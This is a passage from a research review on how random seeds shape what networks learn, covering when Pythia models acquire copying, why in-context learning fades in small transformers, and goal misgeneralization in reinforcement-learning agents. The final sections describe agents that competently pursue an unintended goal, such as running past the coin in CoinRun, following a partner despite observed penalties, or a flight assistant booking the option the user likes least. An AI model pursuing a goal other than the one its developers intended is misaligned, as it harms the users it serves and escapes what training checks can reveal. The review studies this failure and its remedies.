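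For each successful run, they then used a binary search to find the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, because testing all 154 checkpoints in a run would be slow. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, then searched the first half if the model answered correctly and the second half if it didn't. They kept halving until they had two neighbouring checkpoints with a failure at the first and a success at the second, which takes about eight tests. They took the midpoint of the two as the onset time, which is accurate to within about 500 steps for most of training.

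The onsets were scattered across training, even among runs of the same size. As size increased, onsets tended to come earlier and a smaller share of runs had none. At the two largest sizes, every run had an onset.

Three other tasks showed the same general pattern at different stages of training. Even small models learned early to complete a word that had appeared before in the text, such as "attention" after "atten". The ability to continue a numbered list also appeared suddenly, and sooner in larger models. The hardest task was to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Models with about 124 million weights often lacked this skill in most seeds. The model size at which the seed stops determining success therefore depends on the skill, and a developer can't infer it from the size for another skill.

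The early success on repeated words suggests that runs which failed on the number string could still have had working induction heads. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also supports this. It retrained the 14-million-weight Pythia, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and observed induction heads forming, so even the smallest architecture can build the circuit. When a run fails a particular copying question, the circuit may be too weak or imprecise for that question, or the model may not apply it there. Comparing the heads' matching scores in successful and failed runs would help distinguish these explanations.

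### Moving attention patterns back in time

To find out what changes inside a model at the onset, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, a form of patching.

They gave the prompt to the later model and recorded each head's attention distribution. They then gave the same prompt to the earlier model, but forced one head to use that head's recorded distribution, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. After doing this for every head, they excluded those that had only learned to attend more to the first token, which heads often do when they are otherwise inactive. They then patched the 16 remaining heads with the largest effect all at once.

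Patching the 16 heads gave the earlier model most of the later model's skill, and patching fewer gave it less. One of the 16 had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, which are the two parts of the induction circuit. Before the onset, both heads had spread their attention almost evenly.

The patch changes only where a head attends, so the information the head carries forward still comes from the earlier model's weights. The earlier model could therefore already use the right token once the head attended to it. In terms of Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits, the copying part seems to have largely formed already, while attention to the right places developed last.

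Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so some of the gain may be specific to that prompt. Also, the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the test identifies only the last missing component, not everything that had to develop over the preceding tens of thousands of steps.

Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks support the same conclusion from the start of training. In one, the network was given rows of colored cells in which each cell depended on three neighboring cells in the row above. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells per row no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged the attention heads towards the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. In the other task, each output depended on a few scattered inputs, and networks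 with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. Finding where to attend was the slow part of both tasks.

The training data can speed up this search. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights from four seeds, either on ordinary text alone or first briefly on artificial sequences, such as strings of nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. Models that started on the artificial sequences learned to complete repeated words earlier, even counting the extra training, but the sequences did not consistently help with numbered lists. No run learned to repeat the number string within the experiment's 5,000 steps.

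### What a binary search and a single prompt can miss

The binary search works only if a run never loses the skill after acquiring it. Suppose a run answers correctly from step 20,000 to 40,000, fails until step 80,000 and succeeds from then on. It would fail the first test, near step 71,000, so the search would move to the second half and report an onset of about 80,000 instead of 20,000. A run that succeeded in the middle of training and failed at the end would count as never having learned the task.

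Baherwani and colleagues report checking this assumption and finding that it held. It is least safe in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million weights, and fell most in the smallest models. Other skills can also appear and then vanish, as the next section describes. Some of the small runs without an onset may therefore have learned the skill and then lost it, instead of never learning it. Testing every checkpoint of those runs on the same prompt would show which happened.

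Using one prompt per task is a larger problem. In Baherwani and colleagues' example, the prompt ends with 8 and the answer is 9, which a model could also reach by counting. The transplanted heads do show patterns suited to copying, but a correct answer on this prompt alone would not prove that the model copied the 9.

They chose single prompts because the onset differed between prompts for the same task, so combining prompts would have blurred the jump. All ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model copied correctly on the main prompt, but an appendix lists only seven that did so on every prompt tried. With seven successes in ten, the true share of seeds that copy reliably could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The claim that every run at this size learns to copy is therefore true of the main prompt, but if the skill requires copying correctly on every prompt tried, success depends on the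 seed.

The same appendix compares the 16 most important heads for different prompts. On average, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 heads, compared with between 1 and 2 expected by chance. The average was 10 in the original Pythia run and only 2 in seed 9, hardly more than chance. Some runs seem to have one copying circuit that serves many prompts, while others may rely on different heads for different strings. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model may also need separate circuits to control when it copies, and that these form at different times.

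### Stable pretraining and scattered skills

Van der Wal and colleagues concluded from these same runs that pretraining is largely stable. Averaging many skills can hide large differences between runs in each one. Their methods had other limitations that would also have hidden differences in when a skill appears.

They tested the models only every 10,000 steps after step 3,000, so two runs that learned a skill several thousand steps apart could look identical. Four of their eight benchmarks were also too hard for models of any size to do better than guessing, and agreement between seeds on those benchmarks is not evidence of what the models had learned.

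They also applied Hu and colleagues' method, which uses statistics of the weights to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. Apart from two runs, every seed of a given size passed through the states in the same order. At the three smallest sizes, the first change of state came between steps 5,000 and 7,000 on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 700 steps or less. These are also the sizes at which some seeds never learned to repeat the number string. A summary of the whole network can therefore be almost the same whether or not a run has learned a skill, as expected if the skill depends on a few heads.

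The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. During training, their loss spiked, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they returned to earlier states. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the predictions of these two runs were unusually far from those of the other seeds. The weight statistics began to deviate long before accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could not use them to predict a run's final score reliably until about step 120,000 of 143,000.

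This kind of instability is separate from failing to learn a skill. Both unstable runs solved the main copying prompt. Of the three seeds missing from the list of reliable copiers, only seed 3 was unstable; seeds 2 and 8 were not, and the other unstable seed, 4, is on the list. Unstable runs appeared only at the largest size, while outright failures to copy on the main prompt appeared only at the smaller sizes. A developer who checks the loss curve for spikes would therefore find the unstable runs but miss the failures to copy.

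Model size explains another part of the apparent conflict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. Up to about step 256, the seeds' predictions became more alike because all the models were learning how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions diverged as each model began to use context in its own way, although every run was getting better at predicting text. From around step 2,000, when the models' use of long contexts improved and induction heads formed, the predictions slowly began to converge again.

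Larger models trained with different seeds became similar again faster. The smallest hardly did so, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The pattern also explains why van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement on individual benchmark answers peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at 0.5. They suspect that the early models agreed mainly because they all gave the same wrong default answers.

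Models trained with different seeds came to make similar predictions for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for rare words ended further apart than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues tested fewer than 5,000 tokens of English text, but this difference between frequent and rare words is consistent with the results on copying. Frequent words make up most of ordinary text, so an average over such text makes runs look more alike than they are on unusual inputs, such as a string of numbers that the model has to repeat exactly.

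## In-context learning that appears and then fades

The search for onset times in the Pythia models assumed that a run never loses a skill after acquiring it, but small transformers often lose in-context learning (ICL). A network learns to answer from its input, does so for a long stretch of training, and then gradually stops, even though the training data have not changed and the training loss is still falling. This is called *transience*.

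A network that loses ICL still gets its training examples right, because it now recalls the answers from its weights (in-weights learning, or IWL) instead of looking them up in the input. Its training accuracy therefore doesn't show the change. This makes transience different from ordinary forgetting, in which a network trained on English and then only on French may get worse at English, and a test on the old English examples would show the decline. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the usual way to detect transience, which is to train the network on inputs that either strategy can solve and test it on inputs that only ICL can solve.

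### The first demonstration

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues used pictures of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each character had 20 drawings and one fixed label. Each training example had eight labeled pictures and a ninth without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label or recall it from memory. To test in-context learning, they relabeled two characters as 0 and 1 at random, which made stored labels useless. To test in-weights learning, they left the matching character out of the context.

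The main network had 12 layers and trained for up to 50 million steps. Its accuracy on the ICL test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while its accuracy on the IWL test gradually rose and its training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues on the same task had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so ICL had looked permanent. The network almost never saw the same training example twice, because the pictures can be combined in more than 10²⁷ ways and it saw at most 1.6 billion examples. But it saw the same 32,000 pictures repeatedly, so it could memorize those.

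ICL declined about equally steeply at every network depth, and an 18-layer network had a lower peak than the 12-layer one. Wider networks had higher peaks and slower declines. So did networks trained on more characters, probably because each character then appeared less often. ICL also faded, and did so sooner, when the pictures were replaced with word vectors from the Llama language models. However, none of these networks was a language model. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the benefit of a long context stayed roughly constant after induction heads formed.

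A penalty on large weights, if not too strong, stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as training lasted. Singh and colleagues conclude that looking labels up in the context requires smaller weights than storing them. This resembles the common explanation of grokking, in which weight decay favors a general method over memorized answers. Without the penalty, the network moves in the opposite direction to grokking, from the general method to memorized answers.

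### The strategy that replaces ICL

A network that has lost ICL may still use its input. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the appearance and fading of ICL in a transformer with only two layers of attention heads, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used 12,800 characters. Each context contained two labeled pictures followed by an unlabeled one, the query, and one of the labeled pictures always showed the same character as the query.

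They used four test sets to find out how the network chose its answers. In the table, the network has learned during training that character A has label 24 and character B has label 25, and the query is always A.

| Test | Context | Answer from lookup | Answer from the strategy that replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | A labeled 0, B labeled 1 | 0 | A guess |
| IWL | C labeled 26, D labeled 27 | A guess | A guess |
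| Label present | C labeled 24, D labeled 27 | A guess | 24 |
| Flipped labels | A labeled 25, B labeled 24 | 25 | 24 |

A network that could recall every label from memory would answer 24 on the IWL test. At the end of a very long run, the network got only 0.08% of those answers right, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. When the right label was in the context, even next to the wrong picture, the network picked it over the other one 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network has stored which label goes with which character, but it can use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context.

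The flipped-label test shows which strategy dominates, because the two strategies give opposite answers on it. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, the network could use either strategy, but its answers on flipped labels changed from almost always following the context to almost always following its stored associations.

### One shared circuit and one switch

Both strategies use the same attention heads in the second layer. These heads compare the query with each label in the context, attend to the one that matches and copy it to the output. The first layer determines what they compare the query against. While ICL dominates, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the picture before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit, so the label's position carries information about that picture. Later these heads attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe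 that the label's position then carries a stored image of the character that usually has this label, though they could not confirm this directly.

The researchers tested each layer's role by combining weights from different points in the same run. When they put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost exactly as it originally had at those points, except during the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the change from ICL to CIWL stopped there. The second layer therefore stays much the same during the switch, while the first layer changes.

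The shared circuit helps to explain why ICL appears even though it later fades. On data that only ICL could solve, a network trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, but one given the final second layer from a run that had ended in CIWL learned quickly. Pressure to learn CIWL therefore builds half of the circuit that ICL needs, and the half specific to ICL is quicker to learn. In a run trained only on CIWL data, however, the second layer was useful for ICL only between about 10 million and 32 million examples, after which it had become too specialized.

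When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared but CIWL developed on much the same schedule, so ICL is not a necessary step towards CIWL. In another experiment, they disabled from the start the three first-layer heads that ICL had relied on in the main run. ICL still appeared, slightly later, through other heads. ICL in this network therefore does not depend on lucky initial weights in those three heads, although those weights may affect when it appears.

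They summarize the process in a small mathematical model with the loss

(*E*(ICL) + μ) × *E*(CIWL) + α × *C*.

The two *E* terms are the errors that remain in each strategy, and *C* is large when the network keeps both versions of the first layer. The product is zero if CIWL becomes perfect, but μ × *E*(CIWL) remains if ICL does, so a positive μ gives CIWL a permanent advantage. ICL is learned faster because its own part of the model has 20 trainable parameters, compared with 160 for CIWL. ICL therefore appears first, then gives way to CIWL if μ is positive and stays if μ is zero.

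In the real task, this advantage could arise because ICL has to match two different drawings of a character, which never match exactly, whereas a stored label does not vary. Singh and colleagues therefore changed the data so that the matching picture in the context was identical to the query. ICL then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, although its training did not last long enough for ICL to disappear completely even on the original data.

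### Slow memorization and a penalty on attention

Nguyen and Reddy explain the fade without any shared circuit. In their simplified model, described earlier, a perceptron memorizes labels, an attention head looks them up, and the two outputs add together. Once the head has learned to look labels up, the loss is approximately

*c*₃e^(−*w*) + λ*w*²/2.

Here *w* is the readout, which determines how strongly the head's output counts, and λ is the strength of a penalty on it. The factor *c*₃ measures how much the perceptron has left to memorize, and falls from about 1 towards 0. The first term pushes *w* up and the penalty pulls it down, and they balance where *w*e^*w* = *c*₃/λ. The table gives the balance point for λ = 0.001, along with the probability the head alone would assign to the right label.

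| *c*₃ | Readout *w* | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

As the perceptron memorizes, the head has less error to correct, so its benefit no longer offsets the penalty on its weights, and they shrink. The perceptron's arbitrary output on an unfamiliar item can then outweigh the head's output. The head weakens slowly because, while it still works, it leaves the perceptron little error to learn from. At *w* = 5.25, the factor e^(−*w*) slows memorization about 190-fold. Without the penalty, *w* keeps growing and ICL never fades.

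The equations also predict how the losses on the ICL and IWL tests are related from when ICL appears until it fades. In the transformer runs that lost ICL, the measured losses closely followed this prediction. However, Nguyen and Reddy had to penalize the attention head more heavily than the perceptron to make the transformer lose ICL.

That requirement seems to contradict the 2023 results, in which a penalty preserved ICL. The contradiction is partly resolved by experiments that penalized only some of the layers. Singh and colleagues found that ICL still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, and that penalizing only the perceptron layers or the image encoder slowed or prevented the fade. In both studies, then, a penalty works against the component it is applied to. But ICL also faded in the 2023 experiments with no penalty, which contradicts Nguyen and Reddy's explanation.

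The data may explain the difference. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an exact copy of the target item, the condition under which ICL persisted in the 2025 experiments. An inexact match and a penalty on attention may therefore be two separate reasons why a network eventually relies on its memory rather than ICL.

### Accounts from 2026

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* measured how long a general strategy lasts when each training sequence comes from one of *K* random processes. The network can either predict from the pairs of symbols in the sequence, which works for any process, or recognize a process it has memorized. Memorization predicts well from fewer symbols, so it eventually achieves a lower training loss.

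With fewer than about 94 processes, the network memorized them without generalizing first. Above that number it generalized first, and the time before memorization took over grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of processes. Ignoring an offset in the fit, the general strategy would last 4 times as long with 4,000 processes as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. Beyond about 7,000, the network would never have room to memorize the processes, so the general strategy would be permanent. That limit is an extrapolation, and a second method gave an estimate closer to 5,000.

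In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found transience in models that cannot build circuits. They studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. In their task, the context lists pairs of inputs *x* and outputs *y* that follow a linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new *x*. The training data contain a limited number of rules. A model does best on the training data by identifying which of these rules the context follows, but it does best on new rules by fitting a line to the context.

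Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one. Written as a polynomial, the general solution consists mainly of terms that multiply three quantities (an *x* from the context, its *y* and the new *x*). The memorizing solution has similar terms plus more complicated ones, which pull the prediction towards the nearest training rule. A kernel learns simple terms first, so with more data it approaches the general solution and then moves past it towards the memorizing one. On this account, a model generalizes because it has learned the simple terms but not yet all the complicated ones it needs to memorize.

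A network with fixed random features behaved similarly. Its error on new rules fell between roughly 100,000 and 1 million samples and rose again after about 10 million. To test whether the theory also applies to ordinary transformers, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer networks on 256 rules with the same average and spread but different kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. The first of the more complicated terms that would distinguish these rules depend on kurtosis. Memorization began earliest with the usual amount of kurtosis and later with less. With none, the network kept generalizing until training ended.

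### Where the explanations disagree

The accounts give different reasons why memorization replaces in-context learning: an inexact match in the context, a penalty on attention, a lower loss that only memorization can reach, or the gradual addition of detail to a simple solution. They also differ on the role of diversity. In the work on random processes, the number of processes determines how long the general strategy lasts. Turnbull and Simon instead emphasize the statistics of the tasks. They built a set of only four rules from which a fixed-feature network still generalized after a billion samples.

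The first two explanations could be separated by training a single architecture on Singh and colleagues' task, with either exact copies or different drawings in the context, and with or without a penalty on the attention layers. If an inexact match is enough to make ICL fade, ICL should fade with different drawings even without a penalty. If the penalty is also enough, ICL should fade with exact copies and a penalty. Separate studies have already produced results like these, but their networks and tasks differ in many other ways.

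Researchers could test the idea of gradually added detail by taking one of Turnbull and Simon's transformers when it performs best on new rules, freezing its first attention layers and continuing to train the rest. If memorization depends on a switch in those layers, as in the 2025 study, the network should keep generalizing. If memorization adds corrections to a solution that stays in place, later layers could supply them and the network should still memorize. Changing kurtosis alone does not distinguish between these explanations, because a memorizing circuit might also form more slowly when the rules are harder to tell apart.

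### How much the fade varies between seeds

All these explanations concern the typical run. The table shows what each study reveals about differences between seeds.

| Study | Seeds | Differences in rise, peak and fade |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | 2 per experiment | Similar curves, but too few seeds to measure a spread |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025, transformer | A few | Initial weights shifted the timing of the fade; the data seed made almost no difference |
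| Singh and colleagues, 2025, mathematical model | 12 | Timing and size varied; some seeds never left the first plateau |
| Nguyen and Reddy | About 100 per context length; about 250 near the threshold | Wide spread in onset; no spread given for peak or fade |
| *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* | 4 for each number of processes; 64 near the lower threshold | 4 are too few to measure the spread in duration; the 64 either generalized early or not at all in 50,000 steps |
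| Turnbull and Simon | 20 for the kernel | The kernel runs had too little data to reach the fade; no spread given for the transformers |

The seed can clearly affect whether ICL appears. Besides the 64 runs near the threshold, Singh and colleagues report one set of initial weights with which ICL never emerged on the Llama word vectors. Whenever ICL did emerge on those data, it later faded. But no study in the table used enough seeds to show the distribution of fade times, so the best evidence that the seed affects when ICL fades is a few curves from the two-layer network.

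Nguyen and Reddy's equations suggest that seeds that develop ICL later should keep it for a shorter time. The perceptron memorizes at full speed before ICL appears and much more slowly afterwards, so a seed with a late onset has already memorized more of the data. Testing this would require training many seeds on a fixed set of items, with a penalty on attention, for long enough to record both the onset and the fade. The roughly 100 runs per context length cannot test it, because they drew new items at every step, so there was nothing to memorize.

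### An interval instead of an onset

A strategy that can fade has an interval of presence, from its onset *T*(on) to its disappearance *T*(off). If training stops at step *S*, the final network has the strategy only if

*T*(on) ≤ *S* < *T*(off).

Three invented runs of the same training recipe illustrate how the outcome depends on the combination of seed and stopping point. Times are in millions of steps.

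| Run | ICL appears | ICL fades | Present at 3 | Present at 10 | Present at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 5 | 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8 | 9 | No | No | No |

One of the three runs has in-context learning (ICL) at 3 million steps, and a different one has it at 20 million. Run C acquires ICL and loses it between two checkpoints, so a developer who tested only those checkpoints would conclude that the run never learned it.

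The choice of test affects the measured end of ICL as much as its measured onset. In the 2023 study, some networks trained on 12,800 characters had declined on flipped labels while their scores on the ordinary ICL test had not yet fallen. These networks could still look up labels in the context when they had no memorized answer, but they had begun to use the memorized label more often when the two conflicted. A run that ends with ICL still present is censored, like one that ends before ICL appears, because its ICL may be permanent or may not have faded yet.

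Some runs have more than one interval of ICL. When Singh and colleagues added perceptron layers to their two-layer network and trained it on 12,800 characters with only five drawings each, ICL appeared, faded and came back.

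## Which goal a reinforcement-learning agent acquires

A training score doesn't show whether a network has replaced in-context learning with memorized answers. Similarly, it doesn't show which goal a reinforcement-learning agent has acquired, because training rewards actions, and agents with different goals can act the same way throughout training. The difference shows only in a new situation where the goals lead to different actions.

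This is a case of underspecification, in which training does not determine which of several solutions that score equally well the agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated underspecification with several kinds of data, where changing the seed had the same effect as in the BERT experiments described earlier.

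*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that doesn't need a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by searching for three weights that reproduce her past choices. For each flight, it multiplies the price, the number of stops and a night-flight value (1 for a night flight, 0 otherwise) by their weights and adds the results. It then books the flight with the highest total. The first three rows below come from one of the paper's training examples, with prices in arbitrary units. The last two rows show an invented new choice.

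| Flight | Total with Alice's real weights (−1, −5, −3) | Total with the learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Training: price 7, nonstop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Training: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: price 3, nonstop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New: price 9, nonstop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first in training. On the new pair, the learned weights select the expensive night flight, which she would like least. According to Shah and colleagues, which of such solutions a neural network learns depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on random effects such as its initial weights.

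### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The paper distinguishes this failure from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random, and from a wrongly specified reward, which an agent can maximize without doing what the designer wanted. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct, but the agent scores poorly on it in the new situation because it is competently pursuing a different goal.

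Shah and colleagues examined an agent that shows the difference between losing a capability and misapplying one. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles as well as before but followed the partner, even though it received a penalty it could observe at each wrong sphere, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

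Shah and colleagues set three conditions for an example of goal misgeneralization. The model behaves well in training but badly in the new setting. It visibly keeps its capabilities there. Its behavior there is also close to optimal for some nontrivial task, so an observer can attribute a goal to it. Their definition also requires that the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting after a little extra training or prompting, because otherwise the failure would be one of capability.

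The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

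When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests they reached it mainly by accident. Spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

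Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralization was consistent across seeds, and Shah and colleagues report an average over seeds, but neither group gives results for individual runs. As far as these experiments show, the training setup largely determined which goal the agents learned in CoinRun. They went right when the coin never moved during training, and went for the coin when it moved often enough.

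### How often training has to separate the goals

The 2% figure doesn't apply to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a rival goal required different behavior.

| Task | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of separating levels that prevented misgeneralization |
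|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Reach the coin | Go right | 2%; no smaller share tested |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may not rule out a rival goal if the two goals call for different behavior in only a small share of levels. Suppose this share is α, and the return (the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less) lies between 0 and 1 in every level. An agent that follows the rival goal perfectly does as well as possible in all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. Training that only guarantees an average return within ε of the best therefore cannot rule this agent out when α ≤ ε. If α is 1% and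 ε is 2%, an agent that perfectly follows either goal meets the guarantee. The theorem doesn't show which goal the agent will acquire in a given run.

One remedy is to keep choosing training levels in which the agent has high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that follows the rival goal has high regret only in the levels that separate the two goals, so this method trains it on exactly those levels, however rare they are in the original data. In tests on the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every method of this kind produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels separated the goals.

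The strongest version worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But it used a separate program to calculate the best possible return in each level, which is rarely possible outside such small games. When it had to estimate the best return from past attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task, because agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance.

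These results are averages over seeds, which can hide a mixture of successes and failures, as they did for model size. Maps of individual agents suggest that at least some partly succeeded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each setting of the corner maze and moved the cheese around a fixed layout. Some agents reached the cheese in many positions but failed to reach it in others.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

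The seed can matter more when no training level distinguishes between the goals. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to seek a color rather than a shape.

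Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible and had exactly matching colors. Training an agent took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes (single attempts at a maze).

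Most of their experiments used 100 agents that differed only in the seed. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and tested it on the same 1,000 unfamiliar levels for each pair of objects. They measured capability by counting the steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, and a randomly moving one took 96. An agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest may look incapable by this average, but they rarely saw this happen.

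They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent that always heads for the line will sometimes step on the gem along the way. To find out how often, they offered agents a yellow line and an invisible object, and the agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for the line in a share *p* of levels and accidentally reaches the other object first in 20% of levels, whichever one it heads for, the measured preference is

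0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

A measured 80% then means the agent always heads for the line, 20% means it always heads for the gem, and 65% means it heads for the line three times out of four. Testing on 1,000 levels gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents are real.

The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against varied background textures. The table shows what they did when offered a yellow gem and a line of another color.

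| Line offered with the yellow gem | Behavior of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference but remained capable |
| Green | Many preferred the line, others the gem; most remained capable |
| Blue | Some lost much of their capability |

All three rows describe the same 100 agents. Tests with the green line showed that the agents had learned different things. A researcher who tested them only with the red line would have concluded that they seek color and that the seed hardly mattered.

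### One color channel or another

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to how the agents receive images. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels. An agent can find the line using either channel, and nothing in training favors one over the other.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
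|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

The entries assume a black background. If an agent that uses only the green channel has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it can detect only the gem, so it goes there and seems to seek color. If the line is green, the agent detects both objects, and the line looks exactly like the one from training, so it goes to the line and seems to seek shape. An agent that uses only the red channel does the reverse.

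With textured backgrounds, the split differed between red and green lines, though on this account it should have been similar. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures caused the difference, because their colors are unevenly distributed over the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. With gray backgrounds the difference disappeared, although more agents lost capability.

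They then offered the black-background agents a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect of agents that use both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they barely respond to red. In a linear regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56).

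The green channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent choice between color and shape. Agent-8894, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the target's shape as well as a preference for green. The evidence is entirely behavioral. Training agents without a green channel, for example, would test the explanation more directly.

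One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's own results counts against it. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, and they expected no ambiguity. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. The yellow line looks identical to the red line in the red channel, so agents that used only that channel should have preferred the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't explain this result. The target never contained green during training, so nothing determined how an agent should respond to a target that did. The response could therefore have depended on the seed, but nobody has tested this.

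### One agent in 512

Because individual agents varied, Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rare behavior. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so the agents had more ways to find the target. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and used several tools to search the results for clusters and outliers.

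Agent-439 was the only agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Reliance on the blue channel would produce this preference, because white contains blue and yellow does not. But Agents 410 and 1278 very strongly preferred blue lines and did not show Agent-439's behavior, so reliance on blue may not be the full explanation. A developer who trained only 100 agents would probably have missed Agent-439.

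Other agents were unusual in other ways:

- Agents 56 and 3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue.
- Agent-2505 had no color preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in only one channel each.
- Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek put the circle down to chance.

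A search over 512 agents with 22 measurements each will almost always find outliers, so their existence is not surprising in itself. Agent-439 is more informative than most outliers because it passed the capability test. No score on its training task would have distinguished it from the other agents.

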